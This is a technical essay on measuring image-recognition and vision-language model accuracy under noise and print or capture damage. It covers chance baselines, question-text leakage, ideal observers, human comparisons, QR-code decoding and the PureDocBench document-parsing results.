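With 1,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points, so about 95% of chance-level scores land between 8.1% and 11.9%. With 100 images the range is roughly 4% to 16%, and with 10,000 it is 9.4% to 10.6%. A score of 11% on 1,000 images is therefore no evidence that the model extracted information from the noise. Narrowing the range to one percentage point either side of 10% takes about 3,500 images. A tester who runs 20 models at $p = 0.5$ can expect about one to land outside the 95% range by luck.

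Repeating the test with fresh noise works best at $p = 0.5$. At other values of $p$, some images are easier to read than others, so repetition cannot make up for having few images. At 0.5, no image is easier to read than any other, and only its label matters. Ten passes over 1,000 images with exactly 100 of each digit are therefore as good as 10,000 separate images.

A model that gives the same answer to every noisy image scores exactly 10.0% on a balanced ten-class test set every time. Counting how often the model gives each answer will reveal this, and is worth doing whenever a score looks suspiciously exact.

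### Unequal classes and unequal numbers of options

When classes differ in size, expected accuracy is still $\sum q_k\pi_k$, but it need not equal $1/K$. This sum is a weighted average of the class shares, so a model with no information about the image can score as high as the share of the largest class. The MNIST test set has 1,135 ones and 892 fives among its 10,000 digits, so a model that always answers 1 scores 11.35% on pure noise, and one that always answers 5 scores 8.92%. Both scores are outside the 9.4% to 10.6% range for random guessing, though neither model's answers depend on the images.

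Unequal class sizes have a small effect on chance-level accuracy for digits and a large effect for many practical tasks. If 90% of the X-rays in a test set are healthy, a model that always answers "healthy" scores 90% even with every pixel randomised. A tester should therefore compare a noise score with the majority-class floor, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Alternatively, the tester can use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. Without information from the image, the model is right on a share $q_k$ of class $k$, where $q_k$ is how often it answers $k$. These shares sum to 1, so their average over $K$ classes is $1/K$, whatever the class sizes.

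Multiple-choice questions raise a similar problem, because chance depends on the number of options. For *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks that offer between two and five options, so chance ranged from 50% down to 20%. They judged that the raw scores could not be compared or pooled, and cut every question to two options, the right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. For 192 of the questions, they also ran a version with the original options, where chance was about 25%. Six of their models process picture and text separately and pick the best-matching pair. These averaged 50.6% with two options and 24.1% with the original ones, both about chance level despite the large drop.

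In multiple choice, the position of the right answer can act as the class. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, measured how often models pick each of five options, A to E. Averaged over the five possible positions of the right answer, one Gemini model chose A about 34% of the time and E about 5%. This bias neither helps nor hurts a model that sees only noise if the right answer is in each position equally often, but otherwise it can change the model's accuracy by many percentage points.

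### When the question gives the answer away

A vision-language model that receives pure static still reads the question. Asked "What colour is the banana in the picture?", it will answer yellow and usually be right. The independence proof still holds, but separately for each question. The damaged image adds nothing to what the text $t$ (the question and its options) already reveals about the answer, so the best possible accuracy at $p = 0.5$ is

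$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\max_k \Pr(y=k\mid t)\Big]$$

Chance-level accuracy is the accuracy of always choosing the most probable answer given the text. With $K$ options, it equals $1/K$ only if the text makes no option more likely than any other.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for real questions, so testers measure a substitute, the no-image baseline: they withhold the image and score the model on the text alone. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, build two measures on it. With $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}$ for accuracy on undamaged images, $\mathrm{Acc}_{\varnothing}$ for accuracy without images and $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{damaged}}$ for accuracy under some corruption, they define visual gain as

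$$\mathrm{VG} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\varnothing}$$

and relative corruption error as

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{damaged}}}{\mathrm{VG}}\times 100\%$$

Visual gain is a model's accuracy on clean images minus its accuracy without images, and relative corruption error (RCE) is the share of that gain lost when the images are damaged. If a model scores 90% on clean images, 40% without images and 65% on blurred ones, its visual gain is 50 points and the blur has an RCE of 50%. At an RCE of 100%, the model does no better with damaged images than with none, and above 100%, the damaged images mislead it into doing worse.

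Their results show that accuracy without images can be far above $1/K$. Subtracting visual gain from clean accuracy gives the no-image scores of their nine main models. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with ten options each, these scores are between 20% and 27%, at least double the 10% expected from random guessing. On MMBench, a broader test of perception and reasoning, they are between 38% and 45%. A model that scores 24% on MMMU-Pro with fully randomised images is therefore doing about as well as it would without images, although comparing its score with 10% would suggest that it was still using them.

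Rescaling also changes how the blended-noise scores in the previous section look. At the heavier noise setting, Qwen3-VL-32B lost 11 points on MME and 36 on POPE, or 29% and 78% of its visual gain on each benchmark.

Relative corruption error (RCE) becomes unreliable when visual gain is small. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B's visual gain was 7.1 points, measured on 532 questions. If ten of its right answers became wrong, accuracy would fall by 1.9 points, but the RCE would be 26%. Saxena and colleagues point out that the division is always possible because visual gain exceeded 7 points for all their models, but a gain close to 7 points still makes the result imprecise.

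### How much leaks in practice

The leak varies greatly between question sets. It is small in Kang and colleagues' two-option test. They ran 20 models on all 960 questions, with and without the images. For the runs without images, the twelve models that accept text alone received only the question and options, and the eight that need an image received a plain grey one. Accuracy fell from 57–94% with the images to 49–60% without them. The strongest model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, fell from 93.5% to 55.2%. GPT-4.1 had the largest leak, scoring 59.6% without the images.

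Most of these scores are close to 50%, but not all of them can be explained by guessing. On 960 two-option questions, a random guesser's score should stay within about 3 points of 50%, and 12 of the 20 models scored above 53.2%. The text evidently helps a little. Discarding the questions that a model answers correctly without the image is a poor remedy, because guessing gets about half of two-option questions right, so most of the discarded questions would be good ones.

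Lin and colleagues found that models can score far above chance even when every image is replaced with noise. They wanted to know whether models look at images or rely on what usually goes together in the world, such as camels and deserts. They used a language model and an image generator to make ordinary scenes and strange ones, such as a gorilla living underwater, and wrote five-option questions about both. They then replaced the images with noise and tested eight models on one type of question from each set: common-sense questions about the ordinary scenes, and questions asking for the odd feature of the strange ones. The models still averaged over 95% on the ordinary scenes, where blind guessing would give 20%, but did much worse on the strange scenes.

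A noise test on those ordinary questions would be nearly useless. Accuracy could fall by only about 5 points between a perfect score and the score on pure static, so a model would appear almost immune to noise. The researchers' program also recorded any reply without a recognisable option letter as A, so a model that refused to answer because it could see only noise would still be marked correct whenever A was the right answer.

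The layout of a test can also leak the answers. In a control experiment with pictures of 3D objects made of small blocks, researchers asked models how many blocks each object had. The five options were in order of size, and the correct one was always in the middle. Gemma4-31B, an open model from Google, scored 78% with the images. Without them, it scored 100% because it chose the third option every time. GLM-4.6V-Flash rose from 80% to 87% without the images, while Qwen3.5-27B fell from 92% to 56%, still far above the 20% expected from guessing. When the models had to write the number themselves, Gemma and Qwen got none right without the images.

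The same experiments included a yes-or-no question about whether an object had a column above a certain height. One answer was right 77% of the time. Without images, Qwen always gave the common answer and scored 77%, while Gemma and GLM always gave the rare one and scored 23%. With images, GLM scored 78%. Its visual gain of 55 points suggests that it relies heavily on the picture, yet it scored only one point higher than always giving the common answer would. A model's no-image score can be well below the accuracy achievable from the text and the class sizes alone. The safest floor for a noise test is therefore the highest of $1/K$, the majority-class share and the no-image score.

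Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, wrote new questions about 540 images, designed to depend on the image, and had a language model judge the answers. Without the images, six open models scored between 1% and 9%. On the images' original, easier questions, removing the images lowered accuracy from between 40% and 69% to between 5% and 9%. Singla and colleagues conclude that the questions cannot be answered from the text. That is probably true of most of them, and the contrast with Lin and colleagues' 95% is striking. But a model that replies that it can't see an image scores zero even when the text gives the answer away, so the 1% to 9% may understate how many questions can be answered from the text.

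### Models that answer anyway, and models that decline

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) studies mirages, a term from earlier work for confident answers about an image the model never received. Its questions come from ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image.

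The 46.1% figure is hard to interpret because a lucky correct answer is more likely with five models than with one. If five models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 76% of the time. With ten options, it would be 41%. Real models tend to make similar guesses, which lowers these numbers, but 46.1% clearly can't be taken as the share of questions that can be answered from the text alone. The gain in accuracy from having the image is more informative, and it ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points across the ten domains. In the domain with the smallest gain, replacing every image with static might lower a model's accuracy by about one point.

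Ahmed and colleagues also explain why models ignore images, using the same kind of quantity as the capacity argument above. Models learn by minimising a loss, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. They prove that the best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it by exactly

$$I(A;V\mid Q)$$

the information that the image $V$ carries about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. If the questions mostly give away their answers, this is close to zero, and training hardly rewards looking at the picture. Random inversion at $p = 0.5$ has the equivalent effect at test time, since it reduces the information in the damaged image to exactly zero for every question.

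Ordinary training data contains no missing or mismatched images, so models don't learn how to respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model given such an image answers as if it had seen a typical one for that kind of question. In their tests, models gave these "mirage" answers to between 45% and 88% of questions that came with a blank or wrong image. Training the models on examples where the correct response to such an image was to decline cut the rate to between 3% and 18%, and eliminated mirages on blank images. However, the models then sometimes declined when the image was fine, from 3.5% to 25% of the time in four training runs of one model.

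The researchers used black images rather than static, but a model trained this way would probably also decline to answer about a fully randomised image. If refusals count as mistakes, as "unknown" did in the POPE test, the model will score close to zero at $p = 0.5$.

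## Whether chance-level accuracy means the image is unreadable

Suppose a digit classifier scores 10% at an inversion rate of 0.3. It is tempting to conclude that 0.3 is too noisy for a fair test, because the image no longer shows a digit. The argument goes like this:

1. If damaged images hold no information about their labels, every model scores at chance level.
2. This model scores at chance level.
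3. So the damaged images hold no information about their labels.

The previous section proves step 1, and step 2 is a measurement, but step 3 doesn't follow from them. A model will score at chance if the images hold no usable information, but it can also score at chance because it fails to use information that is there. The argument needs a further premise, that this particular model would beat chance if the images held any usable information. Even if a hundred models scored at chance, another might still read the digits at 0.3 accuracy, which would prove that the information is there.

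We should therefore separate three limits, each the inversion rate at which accuracy drops to chance. The image's limit is the rate for the ideal observer, the classifier that makes the best possible use of the information left in the damaged image. The human limit is the rate for human readers, and the model's limit is the rate for the model being tested. The human and model limits can be far below the image's limit but never above it.

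Random inversion makes the digits impossible to tell apart only when the inversion rate is exactly 0.5. At any lower rate, the noisy 3s still differ slightly, as a group, from the noisy 7s, so an ideal observer can do better than guessing, though perhaps only by a small margin. Testers usually find it more useful to know how much accuracy the images still allow at rates such as 0.3 or 0.45.

### The ideal observer's curve

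In simple cases we can calculate this. *Seeing and Hearing a Word*, a study of how well people recognise words in noise, describes the ideal observer's method when all the signals are equally common. The observer calculates how likely each possible clean signal is to have produced the noisy stimulus, then chooses the most likely one.

Suppose an observer knows exactly what one particular 3 and one particular 7 look like, and has to decide which of them a noisy image shows. If each has 100 ink pixels and they share half of them, the two patterns differ in $m = 100$ pixels. They agree on the other 684, so the noise there is equally likely under both and the observer can ignore it. Each of the 100 differing pixels matches the correct digit with probability $1-p$. These pixels are equally informative, so the best rule is to choose the digit that matches more of them and toss a coin if there is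 a tie.

The number of right votes has mean $m(1-p)$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{mp(1-p)}$, and the observer succeeds when it exceeds $m/2$. Using the normal approximation, the accuracy is

$$A_{\text{ideal}}(p)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-2p)\sqrt{m}}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution again. A similar calculation works for ten known patterns, if every pair differs in 100 pixels.

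| Inversion rate | Ideal accuracy, two patterns | Ideal accuracy, ten patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | over 99.99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.35 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 98% | 89% |
| 0.45 | 84% | 48% |
| 0.49 | 58% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% |

At 0.3, the ideal observer confuses the 3 and the 7 once or twice in 100,000 attempts, so a model at chance level on such patterns is failing to use information that the image still contains.

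As with channel capacity, how much noise an image can tolerate depends on its number of pixels. If we scan the same 3 and 7 at ten times the resolution in each direction, they differ in 10,000 pixels, and the ideal accuracy at an inversion rate of 0.49 rises from 58% to 98%. So no inversion rate below 0.5 makes every image unreadable.

### Why handwritten digits are harder

The observer above knew exactly which 3 to look for. Handwritten 3s vary in slant, thickness and position, and two people's 3s may differ in more pixels than a 3 and an 8 written by the same person. To judge how well "3" explains a damaged image $z$, an ideal observer has to consider every possible 3 and weight it by how common it is:

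$$\Pr[z\mid 3]=\sum_{x}\Pr[x\mid 3]\;p^{\,d(x,z)}(1-p)^{784-d(x,z)}$$

Here $d$ is again the number of differing pixels. Each additional candidate raises the chance that some wrong pattern will match the damaged image better than the true one. At $p = 0.4$, a single wrong pattern that differs from the true one in 100 pixels matches better about 2% of the time. Among 1,000 such patterns, about 20 will match better on average.

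The curve for real digits should therefore lie below the curve for fixed patterns with similar spacing, but we can't say exactly where, because nobody knows the full distribution of handwritten 3s. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) notes that ideal observers have typically relied on simple models of how images arise, because realistic ones were unavailable, and that trained deep networks can now approximate an ideal observer. Apart from sampling error, a trained network's accuracy can't exceed the ideal observer's, so it is a lower bound on the accuracy the images allow.

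A model's accuracy on corrupted images is a lower bound on the best possible accuracy, and the gap between the two varies. In *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity* (2019), a network matched an ideal observer at detecting some patterns in noise and fell short on others. On binarised MNIST at a corruption rate of 0.35, the hybrid model of Tsybina and colleagues reached 90% accuracy, so the best possible accuracy is at least 90%, even though their small convolutional network was at chance.

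### A classifier built to fail

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) showed by construction that a network with over 90% accuracy on clean images need not make any use of noisy ones. Chance-level accuracy therefore doesn't establish that an image is unreadable, even when the model is good.

A network classified 92.0% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It still classified 87.3% correctly after random noise of up to 8 steps, on a scale from 0 to 255, was added to every colour value. Such changes are barely visible. A separate model estimated how probable each image was, given the photographs that model was trained on, and gave unusual images a high score. Only 175 of the 10,000 clean test images scored 4.5 or more, compared with 9,874 of the noisy ones.

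Their new classifier returns the original network's answer for images that score below 4.5 and a random label for all the others. Its expected accuracy is

$$0.9825\times 92\%+0.0175\times 10\%\approx 90.6\%$$

on clean images, and

$$0.0126\times 87.3\%+0.9874\times 10\%\approx 11.0\%$$

on noisy ones. This classifier is almost as accurate as the original on clean photographs and almost at chance under noise that people hardly notice. Song and colleagues conclude that tolerance of random noise comes from a tendency that many neural networks share, and that high accuracy on clean images doesn't guarantee it.

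Nobody would build this classifier for practical use, but a vision-language model that declines to answer about unusual images behaves in a similar way.

### People and networks on the same noisy images

Testers often treat an image as unreadable when people can't read it. This is a reasonable rule for deciding whether a label still makes sense, but the image could contain enough information to identify what it shows even when people can't, because people are far from ideal observers.

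Vision scientists measure the gap between a person and the ideal observer as efficiency. A person who needs ten times the ideal observer's signal energy to reach the same accuracy in noise has an efficiency of 10%. In *Seeing and Hearing a Word*, ten observers identified printed three-letter words with an efficiency of 3.4%, so they needed about 30 times the ideal's signal energy. The ideal observer in that experiment was given the only ten possible words and their exact appearance in the Courier font, and people generally have no practice using such information.

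*Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time* (2020) compares a person with a trained network on the same recognition task. The network tolerated noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 about as well as the person tolerated 0.06, so the person's efficiency was roughly 0.6% of the network's. The comparison used one observer who had to respond within set times, so the exact figure means little, but these limitations are unlikely to account for such a large difference.

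The best-known comparison of people and networks under graded damage initially showed that people were more robust to nearly every distortion, by a large margin for added noise and blur. For *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) collected 82,880 human responses to photographs with twelve kinds of distortion. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of patterned noise, and the person chose one of 16 categories, so chance was 6.25%. Three networks trained on ordinary photographs did the same task. Under strong noise, one of them answered "bottle" for almost every image.

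The same researchers then trained new networks on distorted photographs, training each network on one kind of distortion. These networks beat people by a wide margin on their own distortion, and the ones trained on noise scored above 70%. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was near chance on uniform noise, where each pixel shifts by a random amount within a fixed range, and vice versa. Even networks trained on every other distortion tested reached only 11% to 14% on the noise they had not seen.

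On the same noisy photographs, one network scored near chance and another, which differed only in its training, scored above 70%. This is very strong evidence against step 3 of the argument.

People's lead over networks has now mostly disappeared. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) reasoned that modern models had already been trained on images with ordinary noise and blur, so for *LAION-C* they designed six deliberately artificial distortions. They tested 58 models and 19 people, again with 16 categories. People had 2.5 seconds to look at each image. The table gives accuracy (%) averaged over five severities. For models, it shows the highest score among those that Li and colleagues list individually.

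| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic (small pictures replace each tile) | 51 | 58 | 54 |
| Vertical lines (short strokes replace the image) | 44 | 55 | 58 |
| Glitched (shifted strips and colours) | 71 | 79 | 78 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53 | 63 | 99 |
| Geometric shapes drawn on top | 34 | 40 | 81 |
| Stickers pasted on top | 29 | 36 | 53 |

On the bottom three rows, the best models were far ahead of people. At the highest severity the stickers cover more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models recognise it from bits of background. Relying on background may be undesirable, but the models' accuracy shows that an image can hold usable information that people don't use.

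Li and colleagues also tested whether their hardest images were still solvable. They trained one strong model further on more than 336,000 photographs with the same distortions, then tested it again. At the top severity of vertical lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. On the mosaic, it rose from 14.3% to 69.6% at the fourth severity and from 14.7% to 47.7% at the fifth. Before the extra training, a tester could easily have concluded that the mosaic images at these two severities were nearly unreadable.

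Li and colleagues describe the retrained scores as an upper bound that no normal model should be expected to reach. The scores are also a lower bound on how much information the images contain, since a better-trained model might extract more. If a retrained model stayed at chance, that would be some evidence that the information was gone, and stronger evidence the more training the model had received, but not proof.

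### Chance-level people as a cut-off

Researchers still use chance-level performance to decide which images are meaningful. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed human responses to photographs in 65 combinations of distortion and severity, with four participants for each. People scored significantly above chance in 54 of them. The researchers measured how far each combination lowered human accuracy and sorted them statistically into four groups. The hardest group was exactly the 11 combinations at chance level. They excluded this group on the grounds that its images contain too little information for recognition.

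The exclusion suits their purpose, which was to find out whether models make the same mistakes as people. At these severities people no longer made the same mistakes as one another, so there was little human pattern to compare. The data don't fully support their explanation, though. Four people's failure to beat chance shows only that the images lack sufficient information for people under those viewing conditions. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), which uses the same collection of human responses, describes those conditions as a 200-millisecond glimpse followed by a noise mask designed to interrupt further processing in the brain. With a longer look, people might well recognize images at higher severities.

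The cut-off can also mislead when a model scores at chance on images that people can read. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut up and recombined the characters of 100 Chinese idioms, and overlaid the two halves of 100 English words in red and green. Native readers identified all of them. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered at most about 5% of the idioms exactly, even with hints about how the images were made, and no model exceeded 20% on the English words. Guessing scores practically zero when a model has to write out the answer, so the idiom results are close to chance even though the images are readable.

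Those models are more than a year old, but the gap has not closed everywhere. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine local cues into a whole. On one 60-item form of the test, two people averaged 66.7%, while GPT-5.5 scored 18.3% and the best of three models scored 30.0%. Two people are a small sample, and whether people or models do better depends on the task. In one family of tasks, people scored 89% and the best model 18%, but in another, people scored 71% and the best model 88%.

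Of the 120 items in the test, 107 were solved by at least one participant, but only 80 by a majority. An item that only one person solves is still readable, so the judgment that people can't read an item depends on which people a tester asks and how many. Neither people nor models can stand in for the ideal observer, because which of them does better changes from task to task.

### QR codes and the reader's knowledge

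QR codes are a useful comparison because we can calculate when a standard reader will fail. They are also black and white, so flipping random modules (the small squares) does the same kind of damage as random inversion.

A QR code stores its message in groups of eight modules called codewords, and adds extra codewords that let a reader repair errors. Sikka Bajaj (2024), in *Reliability on QR Codes and Reed-Solomon Codes*, explains that if any two valid sequences differ in at least $2t+1$ positions, a sequence with up to $t$ errors is still closer to the right one than to any other, so the reader can always correct it. In the type of code that QR uses, it takes two repair codewords to correct one damaged codeword. A fairly small QR code (version 3, at the lowest level of protection) has 55 data codewords and 15 repair codewords, so it can survive damage to any seven of its 70 codewords.

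Random flips don't spread evenly. Two may land in the same codeword and count as one error. Yoda, Kawamoto and Kera (2025), in *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions*, derived the resulting success rate. For $n$ flips among $M$ codewords, it is the share of all possible placements that damage at most $t$ codewords:

$$P(n)=\frac{1}{\binom{8M}{n}}\sum_{k\le t}\binom{M}{k}S_k(n)$$

Here $S_k(n)$ is the number of ways to place the $n$ flips in $k$ chosen codewords so that each is hit at least once. The full formula also covers flips in two other areas, one with its own protection and one that carries no data. For the version 3 symbol, it gives a success probability of 100% up to seven flips, about 59% at eight, 24% at nine and 8% at ten. By 20 flips, about 3% of the modules involved, success is practically impossible.

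Yoda and colleagues then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, on 500,000 QR codes containing popular web addresses. They gave it the modules as a string of bits, so it didn't have to find the symbol in a photograph. Every code used the same masking pattern. With more than nine flips, it succeeded more often than the formula allows, and it sometimes recovered the address after 20 flips. Training on damaged codes improved it much further.

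The researchers describe this as exceeding the theoretical error-correction limit. That limit applies to the standard decoding procedure, not to the image. The procedure treats every possible message alike and doesn't search for a valid sequence once too many codewords are wrong. The transformer recovered the 17-character address casino-x-dawn.bet after 20 flips. This address takes up about 19 of the 55 data codewords, and the QR standard fills the rest with a fixed pattern. A decoder that uses this pattern can ignore any damage there, and one that also uses the typical form of web addresses can guess at damaged letters.

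The transformer seems to have relied on this sort of knowledge. Flips in the repair codewords, the part of the symbol designed for correcting errors, hardly affected it, which means that it ignored them. It had learned the regularities of English words and of endings such as ".com". On undamaged codes, it correctly read 99.5% of addresses made of correctly spelled English words but only 88% of those made of misspelled ones. For example, it turned "acrfreedoz.io" into "acrfreedom.io". When the text had no ending like ".com", it was right only 3% of the time, and its usual mistake was to add one.

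How much corruption an ideal observer can tolerate in a QR code depends on which messages people are likely to encode. At some noise levels, it could recover a popular web address but not a random string of the same length. Likewise, an observer that knows there are only ten fixed digit patterns can tolerate more noise than one that has to allow for every style of handwriting. Naming a digit also takes much less information than reproducing a web address exactly. At $p = 0.5$, random inversion removes all information about any image. Below that, "unreadable" has a definite meaning only once the tester has specified the set of possible images, the question, and what the reader knows beforehand.

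## Print and capture defects: how they are simulated and what they cost

Random inversion destroys all the information in an image at a rate of 0.5. There is no similar way to calculate when damage from printers, paper, lamps and cameras becomes total. Testers either simulate this damage in software or produce it by printing and photographing real pages.

### From printer to file

A page picks up defects first when it is printed, then as the paper ages and creases, then when someone scans it or photographs it with a phone, and finally when the device saves the image as a file. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), which introduces the PureDocBench benchmark, simulates this process with 15 operations. The table lists them with their strongest settings. Brightness runs from 0 to 255.

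| Stage | Operation | Effect on the pixels | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Ink bleed | Thickens strokes with a dark grey fringe | 3 pixels, up to 60% strength |
| Printing | Toner variation | Makes ink darker in some areas and paler in others | ±24% |
| Paper | Ageing | Tints the page yellow | 30% tint |
| Paper | Stains | Adds soft-edged blotches | 6 stains, up to 36% opaque |
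| Paper | Wrinkles | Adds faint lines of shading | 6 lines, ±23 levels |
| Paper | Folds | Adds bands of shadow | 2 folds, 40 levels darker |
| Capture | Skew | Rotates the page | ±4° |
| Capture | Perspective | Shifts the four corners separately | 4% of the shorter side |
| Capture | Uneven light | Brightens one side and darkens the other | 30% either way |
| Capture | Defocus | Averages each pixel with its neighbours | 11-pixel window |
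| Capture | Motion blur | Averages along one direction | 7 pixels |
| Digitisation | Resolution loss | Shrinks the image and enlarges it again | 60% of original size |
| Digitisation | JPEG compression | Discards fine detail in small blocks | quality 30 out of 100 |
| Digitisation | Sensor noise | Adds a random number to every colour value | standard deviation 20 |
| Digitisation | Colour shift | Makes the image warmer or cooler | red ±10%, blue ±8% |

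Sensor noise is the only one of the 15 that changes each pixel independently, as random inversion does, but it is much weaker. Its standard deviation is 20 out of 255, or 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the conversion given earlier for Gaussian noise, adding this noise to a crisp black-and-white page and then thresholding it flips about one pixel in 10 billion. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch has fewer than 9 million pixels, so most pages would have no flipped pixels.

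Skew and perspective move pixels instead of changing their values. Rotating a page 1,000 pixels wide by 4° shifts the ends of its middle line by about 35 pixels, often more than the height of a line of text, but the page remains easy to read.

Photographing a screen avoids defects from the printer and paper but adds moiré, wavy bands of false brightness and colour that run across the text. The bands appear because the camera's sensor grid doesn't line up with the screen's pixel grid.

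### Early models of document defects

Researchers were simulating print and capture defects by about 1990, mainly to train and test text-recognition software without labeling thousands of scans by hand. *Document Image Defect Models* (Baird, 1992) proposed a model based on the physics of printing and scanning. Its parameters include resolution, skew, blur, the threshold that separates ink from paper, random variation in the sensor, and small errors in the size and position of each character. By drawing random values for these parameters, a program can generate as many damaged copies of a perfect letter image as the researcher wants.

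The effect of blur depends strongly on the threshold the scanner uses to separate ink from paper. Suppose a black stroke two pixels wide on white paper, with black as 0 and white as 1, is blurred by a bell curve with a standard deviation of one pixel. The middle of the stroke lightens from 0 to about 0.32. If the scanner treats everything below 0.84 as ink, the stroke comes out about four pixels wide and may touch the next letter. With a threshold of 0.3, the stroke vanishes. Touching and broken characters are among the leading causes of errors in text recognition.

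By the same arithmetic, noise is most likely to flip pixels near edges. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Far from any edge, a pixel is fully black or fully white, and it flips with a probability of about 0.6%. Blur makes pixels at the edge of a large black area greyer, which brings them closer to the threshold, so they flip about 17% of the time. The rate falls to 1.5% one pixel further out and 0.7% two pixels further out.

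Tapas Kanungo, Robert Haralick and Ihsin Phillips built this pattern directly into a simpler model. *Nonlinear Global and Local Document Degradation Models* (1995) covers both the large-scale effects of the optics, such as perspective distortion and uneven brightness, and the local damage to each character. The local part has three steps. The program first measures the distance $d$ from each pixel to the nearest character edge. It then flips each pixel at random, with a probability that depends on $d$. In the model's usual form, these probabilities are

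$$\Pr[\text{ink}\to\text{paper}] = \alpha_0 e^{-\alpha d^2}+\eta, \qquad \Pr[\text{paper}\to\text{ink}] = \beta_0 e^{-\beta d^2}+\eta$$

$\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ set how often pixels flip near an edge, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly the flipping rate falls with distance from the edge, and $\eta$ is a constant that applies everywhere. Finally, the program applies a morphological closing, a smoothing step that fills small gaps and joins nearby specks of ink.

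Uniform random inversion is the special case in which $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ are zero and the closing step is omitted, so every pixel flips independently with probability $p = \eta$.

The two settings damage the handwritten 3 of the running example differently. Suppose 170 of its 784 pixels lie right next to an edge of the stroke ($d = 1$) and another 115 are one step further away. With $\alpha_0$, $\beta_0$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ all equal to 1 and $\eta = 0.01$, the flip probability is about 38% for edge pixels, 3% for those one step further away, and 1% for the rest. On average 73 pixels flip, 64 of them at the edge. Uniform inversion that flips 73 pixels flips only about 16 at the edge and scatters most of the others across the blank background. The edge-based damage makes the stroke ragged and leaves the background nearly clean.

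Realistic damage is also correlated, meaning a damaged pixel tends to have damaged neighbours. The closing step adds a little correlation, and stains, folds and shadows add far more. Correlation matters because averaging over neighbouring pixels removes independent noise but does little against a blot. Inverting 78 scattered pixels leaves the 3 easy to read, while a solid blot of the same area, about 9 by 9 pixels, covers nearly half the digit's height.

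Simulated pages may not resemble real ones. *A Statistical, Nonparametric Methodology for Document Degradation Model Validation*, by Kanungo, Haralick and colleagues (2000), proposes a statistical method for checking a defect model. One intended use of such models was in controlled experiments to find the "breakdown points" of recognition systems. *Document image quality* reports an experiment that tried an earlier version of the method by varying six parameters of Baird's model one at a time. The test could often detect differences too subtle to notice by eye, so a simulation can fail it even if its output looks right. Finding out whether such a difference matters to a recognition system requires comparing the system's scores on simulated and real pages.

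### The same pages clean, simulated and captured

PureDocBench makes that comparison for 1,475 pages. Language models wrote the pages as HTML, the code behind web pages, in 66 document types from invoices to medical records, and a browser turned the code into clean images. The code contains the text, tables, formulas and reading order, so it provides the correct answers as well as the images. The designers made two damaged versions of every page, for 4,425 images in total.

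The simulated version of each page uses one of ten preset scenes, such as a fax, a bound book, a repeatedly photocopied sheet or a badly lit page. Each scene combines several operations at moderate strength, 0.6 on the designers' scale, and is applied to 147 or 148 pages. The 15 operations in the table above belong to a separate generator for experiments that vary one defect at a time. For the captured version, people used phones to photograph prints, photocopies and screens, or took screenshots and passed them through social media compression. Some of the prints were creased or bent, and the light ranged from normal to flash, shadow and near-darkness.

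The task is document parsing, or converting the page image into structured text. The score runs from 0 to 100 and averages three parts. The first, text similarity, is based on edit distance, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to correct the output. The other two compare formulas by the characters they display and tables by their structure and contents. A separate score covers reading order.

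Across 58 models, simulated damage lowered the score by 3.34 points on average and real capture lowered it by 11.61. The average score over all three versions was 63.84, so the average on clean pages was about 68.8. Models therefore lost more points to errors on clean pages than to real capture.

General vision-language models lost the least, 1.84 points on simulated pages and 9.30 on captured ones. Specialist parsers that first analyse the layout and then read each region lost the most, 5.17 and 14.23. Specialists that convert the whole page in one step lost 4.14 and 12.99.

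The ranking changed considerably. The table shows the six best models on clean pages and one that climbed a long way.

| Model | Clean | Simulated | Captured | Rank, clean | Rank, captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 87.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 | 1 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.0 | 72.9 | 75.3 | 3 | 2 |
| OvisOCR2 | 81.5 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 4 | 12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.5 | 78.9 | 73.6 | 5 | 4 |
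| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.0 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 32 | 5 |

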